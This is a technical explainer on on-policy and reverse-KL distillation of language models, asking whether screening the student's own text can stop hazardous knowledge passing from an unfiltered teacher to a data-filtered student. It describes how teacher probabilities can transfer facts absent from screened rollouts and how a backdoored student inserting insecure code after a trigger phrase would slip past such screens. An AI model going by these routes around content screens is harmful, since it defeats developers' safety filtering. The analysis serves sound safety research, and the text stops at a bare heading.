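# On-policy and reverse-KL distillation, and what screening the student's text can catch

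## Three ways a teacher model can train a student

Knowledge distillation is a family of methods for training one neural network, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger or more capable, and the student takes less compute to run. Developers of language models use distillation to compress a model for everyday use, to pass a skill such as mathematics or coding to a weaker model and, more recently, to combine several specialist models into one. The methods differ in where the student's training text comes from and in what information the teacher provides about that text. These two choices determine how much a developer can learn about the training by inspecting the text.

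### From a prefix to next-token probabilities

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its input is a prefix: the prompt plus the tokens written so far. From the prefix the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, write this step as

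p(v | prefix) = exp(z(v)/γ) / Σᵤ exp(z(u)/γ)

where z(v) is the logit of token v, the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary, and γ is the temperature. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities and makes the output more random. The software draws one token, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

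Given the prefix "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign a probability of 0.90 to "Canberra", 0.08 to "Sydney" and 0.02 to everything else combined (the numbers are invented). If the model samples "Canberra", the text shows only that word and not the 0.08 on "Sydney", which is just as much a part of what the model has learned.

### Three kinds of distillation

The simplest way is to train the student on text that the teacher wrote. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, did this for machine translation. They trained a teacher, had it translate every sentence of the training set, and then trained a small student on those translations as if they were human ones. The student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality. Its training data included only one translation of each source sentence, the best that a search procedure could find.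 For German to English, that translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability, so the data left out most of the teacher's distribution. The same approach is now used at a much larger scale. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of synthetic reasoning text, at around 10 billion tokens.

A second kind keeps the text fixed and has the student match the teacher's probabilities on it. The classic account is Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, which deals mostly with classifiers. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times greater than its chance of being a carrot. These small probabilities, which they call soft targets, show how the teacher generalises, and a plain label omits them.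 Kim and Rush applied the idea to text by comparing the two models' probabilities at every position of an existing sentence. In the Australian example, the student would read "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and learn to put 0.90 on "Canberra" and 0.08 on "Sydney". It would learn the teacher's slight lean towards Sydney even though the sentence mentions only Canberra.

In an experiment relevant to screening, Hinton and colleagues also distilled a classifier of handwritten digits after removing every 3 from the student's training data, so a search of those images for threes would have found none. The student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong, mostly because its overall bias against answering "3" was too strong. After the researchers corrected that single number, it got 98.6% of the threes right. The student had learned from the teacher's scores on the other digits, which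 indicated which of them looked somewhat like a 3. The case is small, with only ten possible answers, and the researchers chose the correction by its effect on the test set.

In the third kind, the student writes the text and the teacher supervises it. This is called on-policy distillation (OPD), after the reinforcement learning term for training on the learner's own current behaviour. Off-policy distillation instead uses fixed text, usually the teacher's. In OPD, the student samples a response, called a rollout, and the teacher computes its own probabilities at each position. Suppose the student writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The student gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.60, and the teacher gives it 0.08. The per-token score is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, here about −2.0, so training makes the student less likely to write "Sydney" there. Generalized knowledge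 distillation, MiniLLM and Alibaba's Qwen3 recipe all use versions of this method. Lambert lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among other recent models whose developers used newer forms of teacher-student distillation.

*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two methods by what the student receives from the teacher. In the paper's off-policy protocol, the student receives complete responses, sometimes with the teacher's logits. In its on-policy protocol, the student receives a log-probability for each token it wrote.

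### Forward and reverse KL

Matching two sets of probabilities requires a measure of how far apart they are. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives different answers depending on which model comes first. Write T(v) and S(v) for the probabilities that teacher and student give to token v at the same prefix:

Forward KL = Σᵥ T(v) · log( T(v) / S(v) )

Reverse KL = Σᵥ S(v) · log( S(v) / T(v) )

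Forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities, so it penalises the student for missing what the teacher would say. Reverse KL averages over the student's, so it penalises the student for saying what the teacher finds unlikely. A vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, is enough to show the difference (with natural logarithms):

| Case | Teacher's probability of B | Student's probability of B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
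|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student almost never says B, teacher sometimes does | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.367 | 0.100 |
| Student sometimes says B, teacher almost never does | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.367 |

If the teacher's probability of B stays at 0.1, as in the first row, while the student's shrinks towards zero, forward KL grows without limit. Reverse KL levels off at about 0.105, because it averages over the student's own outputs and the student hardly ever produces B. If B is a piece of information that the student lacks, forward KL therefore penalises the gap heavily, while reverse KL barely penalises it.

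Off-policy methods mostly use forward KL. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for language models, equals forward KL plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so minimising one minimises the other. OPD commonly uses reverse KL, but either method can use either direction. Agarwal and colleagues treated the source of the text and the divergence as separate settings, and found that the best divergence varied with the task.

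Di and colleagues prove that, with several teachers, forward KL leads to a weighted average of the teachers' distributions and reverse KL to a normalised geometric mean. Suppose two equally weighted teachers give B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001. For a one-token answer, the average puts 0.45 on B and the geometric mean about 0.03. Under reverse KL, a teacher that gives an answer almost no probability can therefore suppress it even when another teacher is confident in it.

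### Why the student trains on its own text

Developers moved to student-written text because of a mismatch between training and use that researchers call exposure bias. A student trained on the teacher's sentences learns to continue prefixes that the teacher wrote, but when it runs on its own, it has to continue prefixes that it wrote itself, including its mistakes. One odd word puts it in a position that its training never covered, where another error is more likely.

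The problem arose before language models, in imitation learning, where a program learns to drive or play a game by copying an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a worst-case bound of T²ε mistakes when a learner acts on its own for T steps, where ε is its probability of error in situations the expert meets. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, that is up to four mistakes, against 0.2 if errors did not compound. The paper's remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. The number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to T, if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps.

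*Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a teacher model can recover from a student's mistakes. A weak translation model began each sentence and a strong one finished it. On BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, the weak model alone scored 28.6, the strong one alone 33.8 and the combination 31.4. The strong model therefore made up a little over half the gap while continuing text it would not have written itself. The paper's method, ImitKD, built on this by having the teacher correct the student's own text at every step. It mixed that text with fixed examples, mainly early in training, when the student's writing is too poor for it to learn much from. Students trained this way scored 1.4 to 4.8 points higher on translation and summarisation than models trained without a teacher.

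Lambert cautions that the T² bound is only an analogy for language models, because it counts right and wrong actions while distillation compares whole probability distributions. The case for OPD therefore rests more on empirical results than on the proof.

### The filtered student and the unfiltered teacher

Distillation becomes a safety question when a developer has deliberately kept something from the student. A developer can remove hazardous material from the text used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. They filtered documents with a keyword list, and in some versions a classifier then reviewed the flagged documents. The stricter version removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The resulting models, each with 6.9 billion parameters,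 did far worse on the removed topic and showed no loss elsewhere. They also resisted relearning the topic during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

Filtering can also target individual tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed tokens about medicine, their proxy for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Rathi and Radford report that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering for safety, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that the laboratories have not said publicly exactly what they remove or how well it works.

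A filtered student is a model produced by this process. Its developer may later try to improve its reasoning or coding by distilling from a strong teacher whose pretraining data had no such filter. The tamper tests in *Deep Ignorance* do not settle whether this would give the student the knowledge that the filter was meant to keep out. The attackers in those tests had to collect hazardous text to train on, whereas the teacher already has that knowledge.

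If the student trains only on the teacher's text, the developer can screen that text with the filter used on the pretraining data. The filter may miss a hazard, but it checks everything the student learns from.

In OPD, a rollout screen (a classifier or rule that removes hazardous rollouts before the update) checks only the text the student writes. Suppose a filtered student gives a vague, wrong answer to a virology question, and a classifier doesn't flag it. At the position where the name of a particular technique belongs, the teacher may put most of its probability on the right name. If the loss uses the teacher's whole distribution, the update raises the student's probability of that name, even though the name appears nowhere in the screened text.

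However, the teacher scores only the positions that the student reaches, and a student that doesn't know a subject may rarely write a prefix where the teacher's knowledge of it would matter. The two-token example also suggests that reverse KL does little to teach a student to produce text it never produces already. Only experiments can show which effect is stronger, and the answer may differ between types of hazard.

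### Facts, skills and dispositions

A fact is a specific item of information, such as a name, a quantity or a step in a procedure. O'Brien and colleagues isolated factual knowledge with a test of 1,000 questions in two forms. In the open-book form, the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. They lacked the information itself but could still read and use a passage that contained it. Facts are the easiest hazard for a text screen to look for, because a keyword or a short passage can reveal one.

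Skills, meaning abilities to carry out kinds of tasks, are harder to trace to a single passage. A model may build up a skill from many pieces of text that each look harmless. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from scraps of French quoted in English documents. In their own medical tests, the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of examination questions, and their free-form answers to health questions were about a tenth as likely to be correct. These tests require both facts and skills, so a bad answer could reflect missing knowledge, poor reasoning or both.

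A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, whatever the model knows. It may be general, such as a habit of flattery or a readiness to refuse certain requests, or it may be a backdoor, which appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue. Rathi and Radford found that models with little medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so a model can learn a disposition without knowing much about the subject involved. Both filtering studies filtered text by subject, but a disposition need not be tied to a subject. A student with a backdoor that inserts insecure code after a certain phrase will write ordinary code on every other prompt, so if the phrase never appears in the screened rollouts, the screen has nothing to remove.

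## How one round of on-policy distillation works

On-policy distillation repeats a short cycle. In the basic version, information passes between the two models at only two points, marked here in italics:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from a collection and give them to the student.
2. Let the student write one or more rollouts for each prompt, and record the probability it gave to every token.
3. Send the prompts and rollouts to the teacher. *Text passes from the student to the teacher.*
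4. Run the teacher over each rollout and collect its probabilities at every position. *Numbers pass from the teacher to the student's training software.*
5. Compute a loss that measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are.
6. Adjust the student's weights slightly to reduce the loss.
7. Return to step 1 with the updated student.

In the Australian example, the teacher receives the text "The capital of Australia is Sydney". At the last position, the simplest version of the method returns only the teacher's log-probability for "Sydney", about −2.5. The fullest version returns a number for every token in the vocabulary, including the 0.90 for "Canberra". Vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens, so a rollout of 1,000 tokens can produce anywhere from 1,000 numbers to more than 100 million, none of which appear in the training text.

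Scoring a response takes much less time than writing one. A model has to write a response one token at a time, but the teacher can score a finished response in a single pass because all the tokens are already there. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports an average of 868 seconds per training step on two NVIDIA B200 chips, most of it spent generating rollouts. A variant that ran three models over each rollout instead of one took only 20% longer.

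Research runs generate a lot of text. The main experiments in *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) ran for 250 steps with a batch size of 256. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) used 50,000 prompts with four rollouts each, or 200,000 rollouts. A developer can screen a fixed dataset before training begins, but the student generates these rollouts during training, so they have to be screened then.

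### Choosing the text and the divergence

The main methods change some steps of this cycle. Generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the developer two settings. One is the student data fraction, λ, which is the probability that the student generates the batch for a given update. Otherwise, the software uses a batch of existing answers written by people or by the teacher. At λ = 1 the training is fully on-policy, and at λ = 0 it is ordinary off-policy distillation.

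The other setting is the divergence used in step 5. Besides forward and reverse KL, GKD allows a family of measures between them, the generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares each model with a blend of the two, M(v) = β·T(v) + (1 − β)·S(v), where β is a number between 0 and 1:

JSD(β) = β · Σᵥ T(v) · log( T(v) / M(v) ) + (1 − β) · Σᵥ S(v) · log( S(v) / M(v) )

Training behaves much as it does under forward KL when β is close to 0, and under reverse KL when β is close to 1. The blend always includes some of each model's probability, so the divergence is bounded. In the earlier two-token example, where the teacher's probability of B is 0.1, JSD with β = 0.5 levels off at about 0.036 as the student's probability of B shrinks to zero.

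GKD treats each rollout as fixed once the student has written it. The update changes the student's predictions at the positions it reached, but the calculation leaves out how those changes would affect which positions the student reaches next time. Agarwal and colleagues chose this because it makes training stable and takes less computation. It also makes an on-policy update similar to ordinary supervised training on text the student wrote.

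The original experiments used T5 models, which are small by current standards. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students between 77 million and 800 million. Averaged over student sizes, the gains from on-policy GKD were 2.1 times those from older distillation methods in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in school arithmetic. In one summarisation test, the researchers gave GKD only 5% of the news articles and no human-written summaries. The resulting student still beat students trained with two older methods on the full dataset, including the summaries.

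Training on more student-written text generally helped. On arithmetic, performance rose with the share of student-written text once that share exceeded 25%. How well each divergence worked depended on the task. Versions of JSD did best in translation, forward KL did well in arithmetic, and reverse KL was much better than forward KL for training a model to follow varied instructions. Moving towards reverse KL made the student's outputs less diverse.

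Agarwal and colleagues also added a reward to the distillation loss, so that the student trained to match the teacher and meet another goal at the same time. They rewarded summaries that were consistent with the source article, and the student's summaries became more consistent than the teacher's. Some developers now use similar combinations in much larger models.

### Whether a token gets credit for what follows

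GKD scores each position separately, although an early token affects everything the student writes after it. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, took the later text into account by minimising reverse KL over the whole response. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the per-token scores, the credit for the token at position t is

Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

where T here is the length of the response. A token that leads the student into text the teacher finds unlikely therefore takes some of the blame for that text. The student trains on these totals by policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that makes tokens with high credit more likely and tokens with low credit less likely.

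This objective caused several problems, and MiniLLM has a correction for each. The totals are noisy because they depend on which tokens the student sampled. Single-step decomposition reduces the noise by separating the immediate score, rₜ, from the rest of the sum and computing that score's average exactly over the whole vocabulary. The totals also favour short responses, since a long response has more positions that can lower its total, and some students learned to produce empty responses. Length normalization counters this by dividing the credit from later tokens by the number of tokens remaining.

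Small students also found degenerate text, such as a phrase repeated over and over, that received high scores from the teacher. Teacher-mixed sampling makes such text less common by drawing each token from a mixture of the two models:

mixed probability = 0.2 · T(v) + 0.8 · S(v)

Mixing changes what a text screen could catch, because on average one token in five now comes from the teacher's distribution, so text passes from teacher to student as well as from student to teacher. Suppose a filtered student gives the name of a hazardous technique a probability of 0.0001 and the teacher gives it 0.90. The mixture gives it about 0.18, so the name will often appear in the rollout, where a keyword filter could find it.

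Teacher-mixed sampling also produces prefixes that the student would almost never write alone. MiniLLM corrects for the change in sampling by giving less weight to the position where a token the student was unlikely to write appeared, but it does not apply this correction to later positions, in order to limit noise. The student therefore trains at normal weight on what should follow the name, even though it would hardly ever have written the name itself.

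Gu and colleagues tested MiniLLM on students from 120 million to 7 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student, GPT-4's ratings of the answers were 76.4% of its ratings for human-written ones. The figure was 73.7% for a student that matched the teacher's probabilities on fixed text and 79.0% for the teacher. The smallest student's score for overlap with reference answers fell from 24.6 with all the corrections to 23.7 without single-step decomposition, 20.4 without teacher-mixed sampling and 14.7 without length normalization.

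A simpler version appeared in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post by Kevin Lu and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. This version uses the per-token score directly as the advantage, the number that determines how strongly a reinforcement learning update raises or lowers a token's probability. Each token gets credit only for its own score, not for the scores of later tokens. The researchers acknowledge that counting later tokens would be more correct mathematically, but they found no practical gain from it.

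This version needs very little new code, because many reinforcement learning programs already compare the model with a reference copy of itself to keep it from drifting too far. A developer can turn such a program into on-policy distillation by replacing the reference copy with the teacher. Rollouts can also stop before the response is complete, because no score depends on how the response ends.

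One of the company's examples shows how the scores depend on the preceding text. The correct answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan depends on the ice melting, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong answer itself, because it followed predictably from what the student had already written.

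Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable", arguing that a low value always corresponds to text to which the teacher assigns high probability. The MiniLLM experiments suggest that a low value doesn't guarantee good text when the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide to quality. Without teacher-mixed sampling or length normalization, the reverse KL still fell during training, but the students produced repeated, short or meaningless strings to which the teacher gave high probability. Those students were tiny, and the problem may be rarer when both models are strong.

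### A first stage on the teacher's text

On-policy distillation works best if the student can already write responses worth scoring, so many recipes begin off-policy. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained six of Alibaba's smaller models, from 0.6 billion to 30 billion parameters, in two stages (*Qwen3 Technical Report*). The students first trained off-policy on responses that larger models had written, some with a long passage of reasoning before the answer and some without. They then trained on-policy, writing their own responses in either style, and their logits were brought closer to those of a teacher with 32 billion or 235 billion parameters. The loss was a KL divergence, but the report does not state its direction.

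Yang and colleagues also compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. Both runs began with the same 8-billion-parameter student, after its off-policy stage. The tests include a mathematics competition (AIME), programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond):

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
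|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy stage only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with about a tenth of the computing time, and increased the share of AIME problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. The comparison covers only mathematics and code, starts after the off-policy stage, and doesn't count the training of the larger teacher model. The saving in computing time is therefore greatest for a developer who already has a strong teacher and wants several smaller models from it.

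Thinking Machines tried to reproduce the result with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. After off-policy training on 400,000 prompts, the student scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 steps, using around 77,000 prompts with four rollouts each. The company estimated that more off-policy training would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation for the same improvement. The lower figure applies if the teacher's text already exists, and the higher one includes the computation needed to generate it.

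Those multiples depend on two assumptions. The researchers extrapolated from smaller off-policy runs to about 2 million prompts, rather than training on that many. They also calculated the teacher's compute for a 32-billion-parameter model, but they used an 8-billion-parameter teacher because it performed slightly better.

In a more direct comparison, they trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used it as the teacher for the base model it started from. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach its final level, and distillation reached the same level in fewer than ten, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. The teacher scores every token, while a final reward only measures whether the whole response succeeded.

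The researchers repeated the experiment with a single calculus problem, training for 20 steps with 256 rollouts per step, and the student still roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. A screen of that run's text would have covered only 5,120 attempts at one problem about a limit, although the student improved across a whole mathematics competition. Teacher and student came from the same base model, so the training may mostly have brought out abilities the student already had.

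A content filter in such a recipe screens the teacher's text in one stage and only the student's attempts in the next. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* similarly used 20,000 teacher-written solutions before its 200,000 student rollouts.

### Several teachers for one student

By 2026, large developers were using on-policy distillation to combine specialist models as well as to shrink big ones. A developer first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and using software tools. One student then writes responses to prompts from all the areas, and each specialist scores the responses in its area. Developers call this multi-teacher on-policy distillation, or MOPD.

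Xiaomi used this method in the last of three training stages for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) presents it as an alternative to averaging the specialists' weights or having them generate a fixed training dataset. According to *MOPD* (2026), which describes the method in more detail, the student matched or beat the relevant specialist on most benchmarks.

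Other developers have built their own versions. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model trained from twelve specialists, and *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a lighter model for engineering tasks, trained from four. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4, which had more than ten teachers, and also lists NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 and the coding model KAT-Coder-V2. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) covers MiMo-V2.5, a later Xiaomi model that handles images as well as text.

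| Model | Teachers | What the student trains on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists by subject | Token-level scores, with the option of adding rewards for correct results | *A Formula-Driven Survey* |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | Reverse KL over the whole vocabulary | *A Formula-Driven Survey* |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve specialists | Reverse KL over the whole vocabulary, with no other objective | *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* |
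| Micius-Flash | Four specialists | Forward KL over the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens, with all others grouped together | *Micius-Flash* |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Specialists, fine-tuned models and a frozen copy of the student | Token-level scores plus rewards for correct results | *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* |

In the Solar Open 2 design, exactly one teacher scores each response, so the amount of scoring depends on the number of responses and doesn't grow as specialists are added. The developer still has to store all twelve teachers and keep them available, and returning probabilities for the whole vocabulary adds engineering work.

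In Di and colleagues' proof, one teacher's low probabilities can suppress another's answer under reverse KL. This can't happen when each prompt goes to only one teacher. If the chemistry specialist has an undesirable tendency, the other specialists' probabilities can't counteract it on chemistry prompts. A developer investigating the student afterwards would need a record of which teacher scored which rollout.

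A teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. In MiMo-V2.5, a frozen earlier copy handles prompts on which the other teachers would pull the student toward unfamiliar outputs. Thinking Machines used the same idea to restore instruction following that a model had lost in further training. It trained a Qwen3 model on a mixture of internal company documents and chat data, which raised the model's score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. It then distilled from the original model on ordinary chat prompts. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%, even though the teacher had not been trained on the documents.

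### What access to the teacher each method needs

Training on a teacher's text requires only the text, which any commercial chatbot provides, but on-policy distillation requires a teacher that can return probabilities for text it didn't write. The simplest method needs one number per token, and others need much more. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes a method meant to make a student outperform its teacher, and one variant also needs a copy of the teacher from before its reinforcement learning.

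| Method | What the developer needs from the teacher |
|---|---|
| Training on teacher-written text | The text |
| Thinking Machines' version | The log-probability of each token the student wrote |
| Micius-Flash | The probabilities of the 32 likeliest tokens at each position |
| GKD in its general form, Qwen3, Solar Open 2 | Probabilities or logits for the whole vocabulary at each position |
| MiniLLM | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary, available while the student is writing |
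| The extended variant in *Learning beyond Teacher* | Scores from the teacher and from its earlier version |

MiniLLM uses the most teacher time because it samples each token from a mixture of the teacher's and student's distributions. The teacher has to compute its probabilities before each token can be drawn, so it processes the response one token at a time instead of scoring the finished text in a single pass.

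Anyone who has the teacher's weights can use any of these methods, including anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Thinking Machines points out that any instruction-tuned open-weight model can supply the scores. A company that offers its model only through an online service can prevent most kinds of on-policy distillation by withholding probabilities for text that customers supply.

The student and teacher usually need the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because a per-token score only makes sense if both vocabularies contain the token. The simplest solution is to choose a teacher from the student's family, as Qwen3's developers did.

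Cross-tokenizer methods remove this restriction by comparing stretches of text. For example, the student may write "Canberra" as one token, while the teacher's tokenizer splits it into "Can" and "berra". If the teacher gives "Can" a probability of 0.92 and then "berra" 0.98, the product is about 0.90, which the software can compare with the student's probability for the whole word. Comparing full distributions is harder because many tokens in one vocabulary have no exact counterpart in the other, so a method has to match them approximately or leave some out.

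With such a method, the developer of a filtered student could choose a teacher from another company, pretrained on data the developer has never seen. A wider choice of teachers makes it harder to know what the scores might pass on to the student, and may also make training less reliable.

*MOPD* reports an experiment on how closely related the teacher and student need to be. The researchers normally made their specialist teachers from the same starting model as the student. With those teachers, it made little difference whether the loss used only the sampled token or the most likely tokens at each position. They then replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a stronger model from the student's family but with a different training history. Training became unstable under both losses. With the sampled-token loss, one benchmark score fell from 51.5 to 45.6 and another from 65.3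 to 51.6. With the loss that used the most likely tokens, training collapsed at around step 18 and both scores fell below 1.

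## What the teacher's scores tell the student

The teacher's scores affect the student only through the loss, so two runs with the same teacher and rollouts but different losses can teach the student different things. The clearest way to see a loss's effect is to work out how training changes each of the student's logits at a single prefix. Papers on the subject often write p(v) and q(v) for the student's and teacher's probabilities of token v, which the formulas above called S(v) and T(v).

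### The gradient at one prefix

The gradient for a logit measures how fast the loss rises as that logit rises. Training moves the logit the opposite way, so a negative gradient raises a token's logit and a positive one lowers it. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive the gradient for token v under both directions of KL:

Forward KL: p(v) − q(v)

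Reverse KL: p(v) · [ log( p(v) / q(v) ) − KL ]

Here KL is the reverse KL divergence at that prefix, a single number shared by all tokens.

Both formulas follow from the softmax function. Raising the logit of v by a small amount δ raises the log-probability of v by (1 − p(v))δ and lowers that of every other token by p(v)δ. Forward KL depends on the student only through the sum −Σᵤ q(u) · log p(u). The term for v changes by −q(v)(1 − p(v))δ and the other terms together change by (1 − q(v))p(v)δ, so the sum changes by (p(v) − q(v))δ.

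Reverse KL is the average of log(p/q), weighted by the student's probabilities. Raising the logit of v shifts some of that weight towards v, in proportion to p(v). The average therefore changes by p(v) times v's log-ratio minus the KL, with the subtraction done first. The log-ratios also change, but those changes average to zero.

The forward-KL gradient for a token's logit is the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities for that token. The reverse-KL gradient has an extra multiplier, p(v), which is the probability the student already gives the token. If the student almost never writes a token, reverse KL hardly moves its logit, however much probability the teacher gives it.

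*Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on this difference. The method uses forward KL on mathematics problems that the teacher sometimes solves and the student never does, because the student needs to learn something new there. It uses reverse KL on problems that the student sometimes solves, but less often than the teacher, because there the student mainly needs to drop bad choices.

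### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the student almost never writes the last one, D, to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.40 (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Student, p | Teacher, q | log(p/q) | Forward-KL gradient | Reverse-KL gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.560 | 0.3000 | −0.0180 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.916 | 0.1500 | 0.0828 |
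| C | 0.0499 | 0.10 | −0.695 | −0.0501 | −0.0639 |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.40 | −8.294 | −0.3999 | −0.0009 |

The reverse KL is 0.392 + 0.229 − 0.035 − 0.001 = 0.585. For D, the reverse-KL gradient is 0.0001 × (−8.294 − 0.585), or about −0.0009. The forward-KL gradient is 0.0001 − 0.40, or about −0.40, about 450 times larger. Each gradient column adds up to zero because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

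D has by far the largest log-ratio in the table, but multiplying it by D's probability of 0.0001 makes it almost zero. If training moved each logit by exactly its gradient, one forward-KL step would raise D's probability from 0.0001 to about 0.00019, while one reverse-KL step would raise it to about 0.0001005.

Reverse KL mostly shifts probability among the tokens the student already uses. In this example it lowers the probability of B and raises that of C. It also raises A slightly, because A's log-ratio is a little below the average, even though the student already gives A more probability than the teacher does.

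Both losses are lowest at the same point, where the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student-probability factor therefore slows down the learning of D but doesn't rule it out. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, make this point in their study of which teacher errors a student picks up. They analyse a choice between two options, an error with student probability p and teacher probability q, and a correct alternative. The log-odds of the error, logit p = log(p / (1 − p)), then change at a rate proportional to

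Reverse KL: 2p(1 − p) · (logit q − logit p)

Forward KL: 2(q − p)

The factor of 2 appears because one logit falls by as much as the other rises. If the student makes the error with probability 0.0007 and the teacher makes it with probability 0.2, reverse KL gives 2 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 × 5.88, or about 0.008. Forward KL gives 2 × 0.1993, or about 0.4, nearly fifty times as much.

The gap is wider for the filtered student in the earlier example, which gave the name of a hazardous technique a probability of 0.0001, while the teacher gave it 0.90. If we treat the prediction as a choice between the name and everything else, the rates are about 0.002 under reverse KL and 1.8 under forward KL.

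Reverse KL can have a stronger effect than forward KL on behaviour the student already has. If a student chooses an option a quarter of the time and the teacher gives it a one-in-a-million chance, reverse KL pushes it down at a rate of about 4.8 and forward KL at 0.5. So although reverse KL is slow to start a behaviour, it stops one quickly. Piskorz and colleagues point out that these downward pushes have no upper limit and can make training unstable, whereas a forward-KL gradient always lies between −1 and 1.

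### How far the theory reaches

In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) add up the sizes of the gradients over all tokens at a single prefix. Under forward KL, the total is proportional to the distance between the two models' probabilities, so it reaches zero only when the models agree. Under reverse KL, they prove that the total can come arbitrarily close to zero even when the models disagree almost completely. In the four-token example, the total is 0.90 under forward KL and 0.17 under reverse KL.

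The generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence, which GKD offers as a compromise between forward and reverse KL, has the same problem. Strauss and colleagues analyse the equally weighted version and find that it keeps the student-probability factor. A plain average of the forward-KL and reverse-KL losses avoids the problem because the forward-KL term still provides a training signal on tokens that the student never writes. Two compromises between forward and reverse KL can therefore differ sharply in how much the student learns about unfamiliar words.

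They also calculated how many training steps the student needs to bring an unlikely token's probability close to the teacher's. If the student initially gives the token probability p₀, the number of steps under forward KL grows at most in proportion to log(1/p₀). Under reverse KL it grows at least as fast as (1/p₀)ᵃ / log(1/p₀), where a depends on the size of the vocabulary. With two tokens, a is 1 and reverse KL is far slower, but with 100,000 tokens a is only about 0.08, so the proof guarantees a much smaller difference for a real model. The proof also assumes that training adjusts each logit directly, which is not true of neural networks.

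The paper's experiments with real networks are therefore more informative. In one, a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters learned mathematics from larger teachers. Under reverse KL, the tokens that gained the most probability were mostly already likely under the student. Under forward KL, many of the tokens that gained the most started with a low probability, especially when the teacher was large.

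### Which tokens get a score

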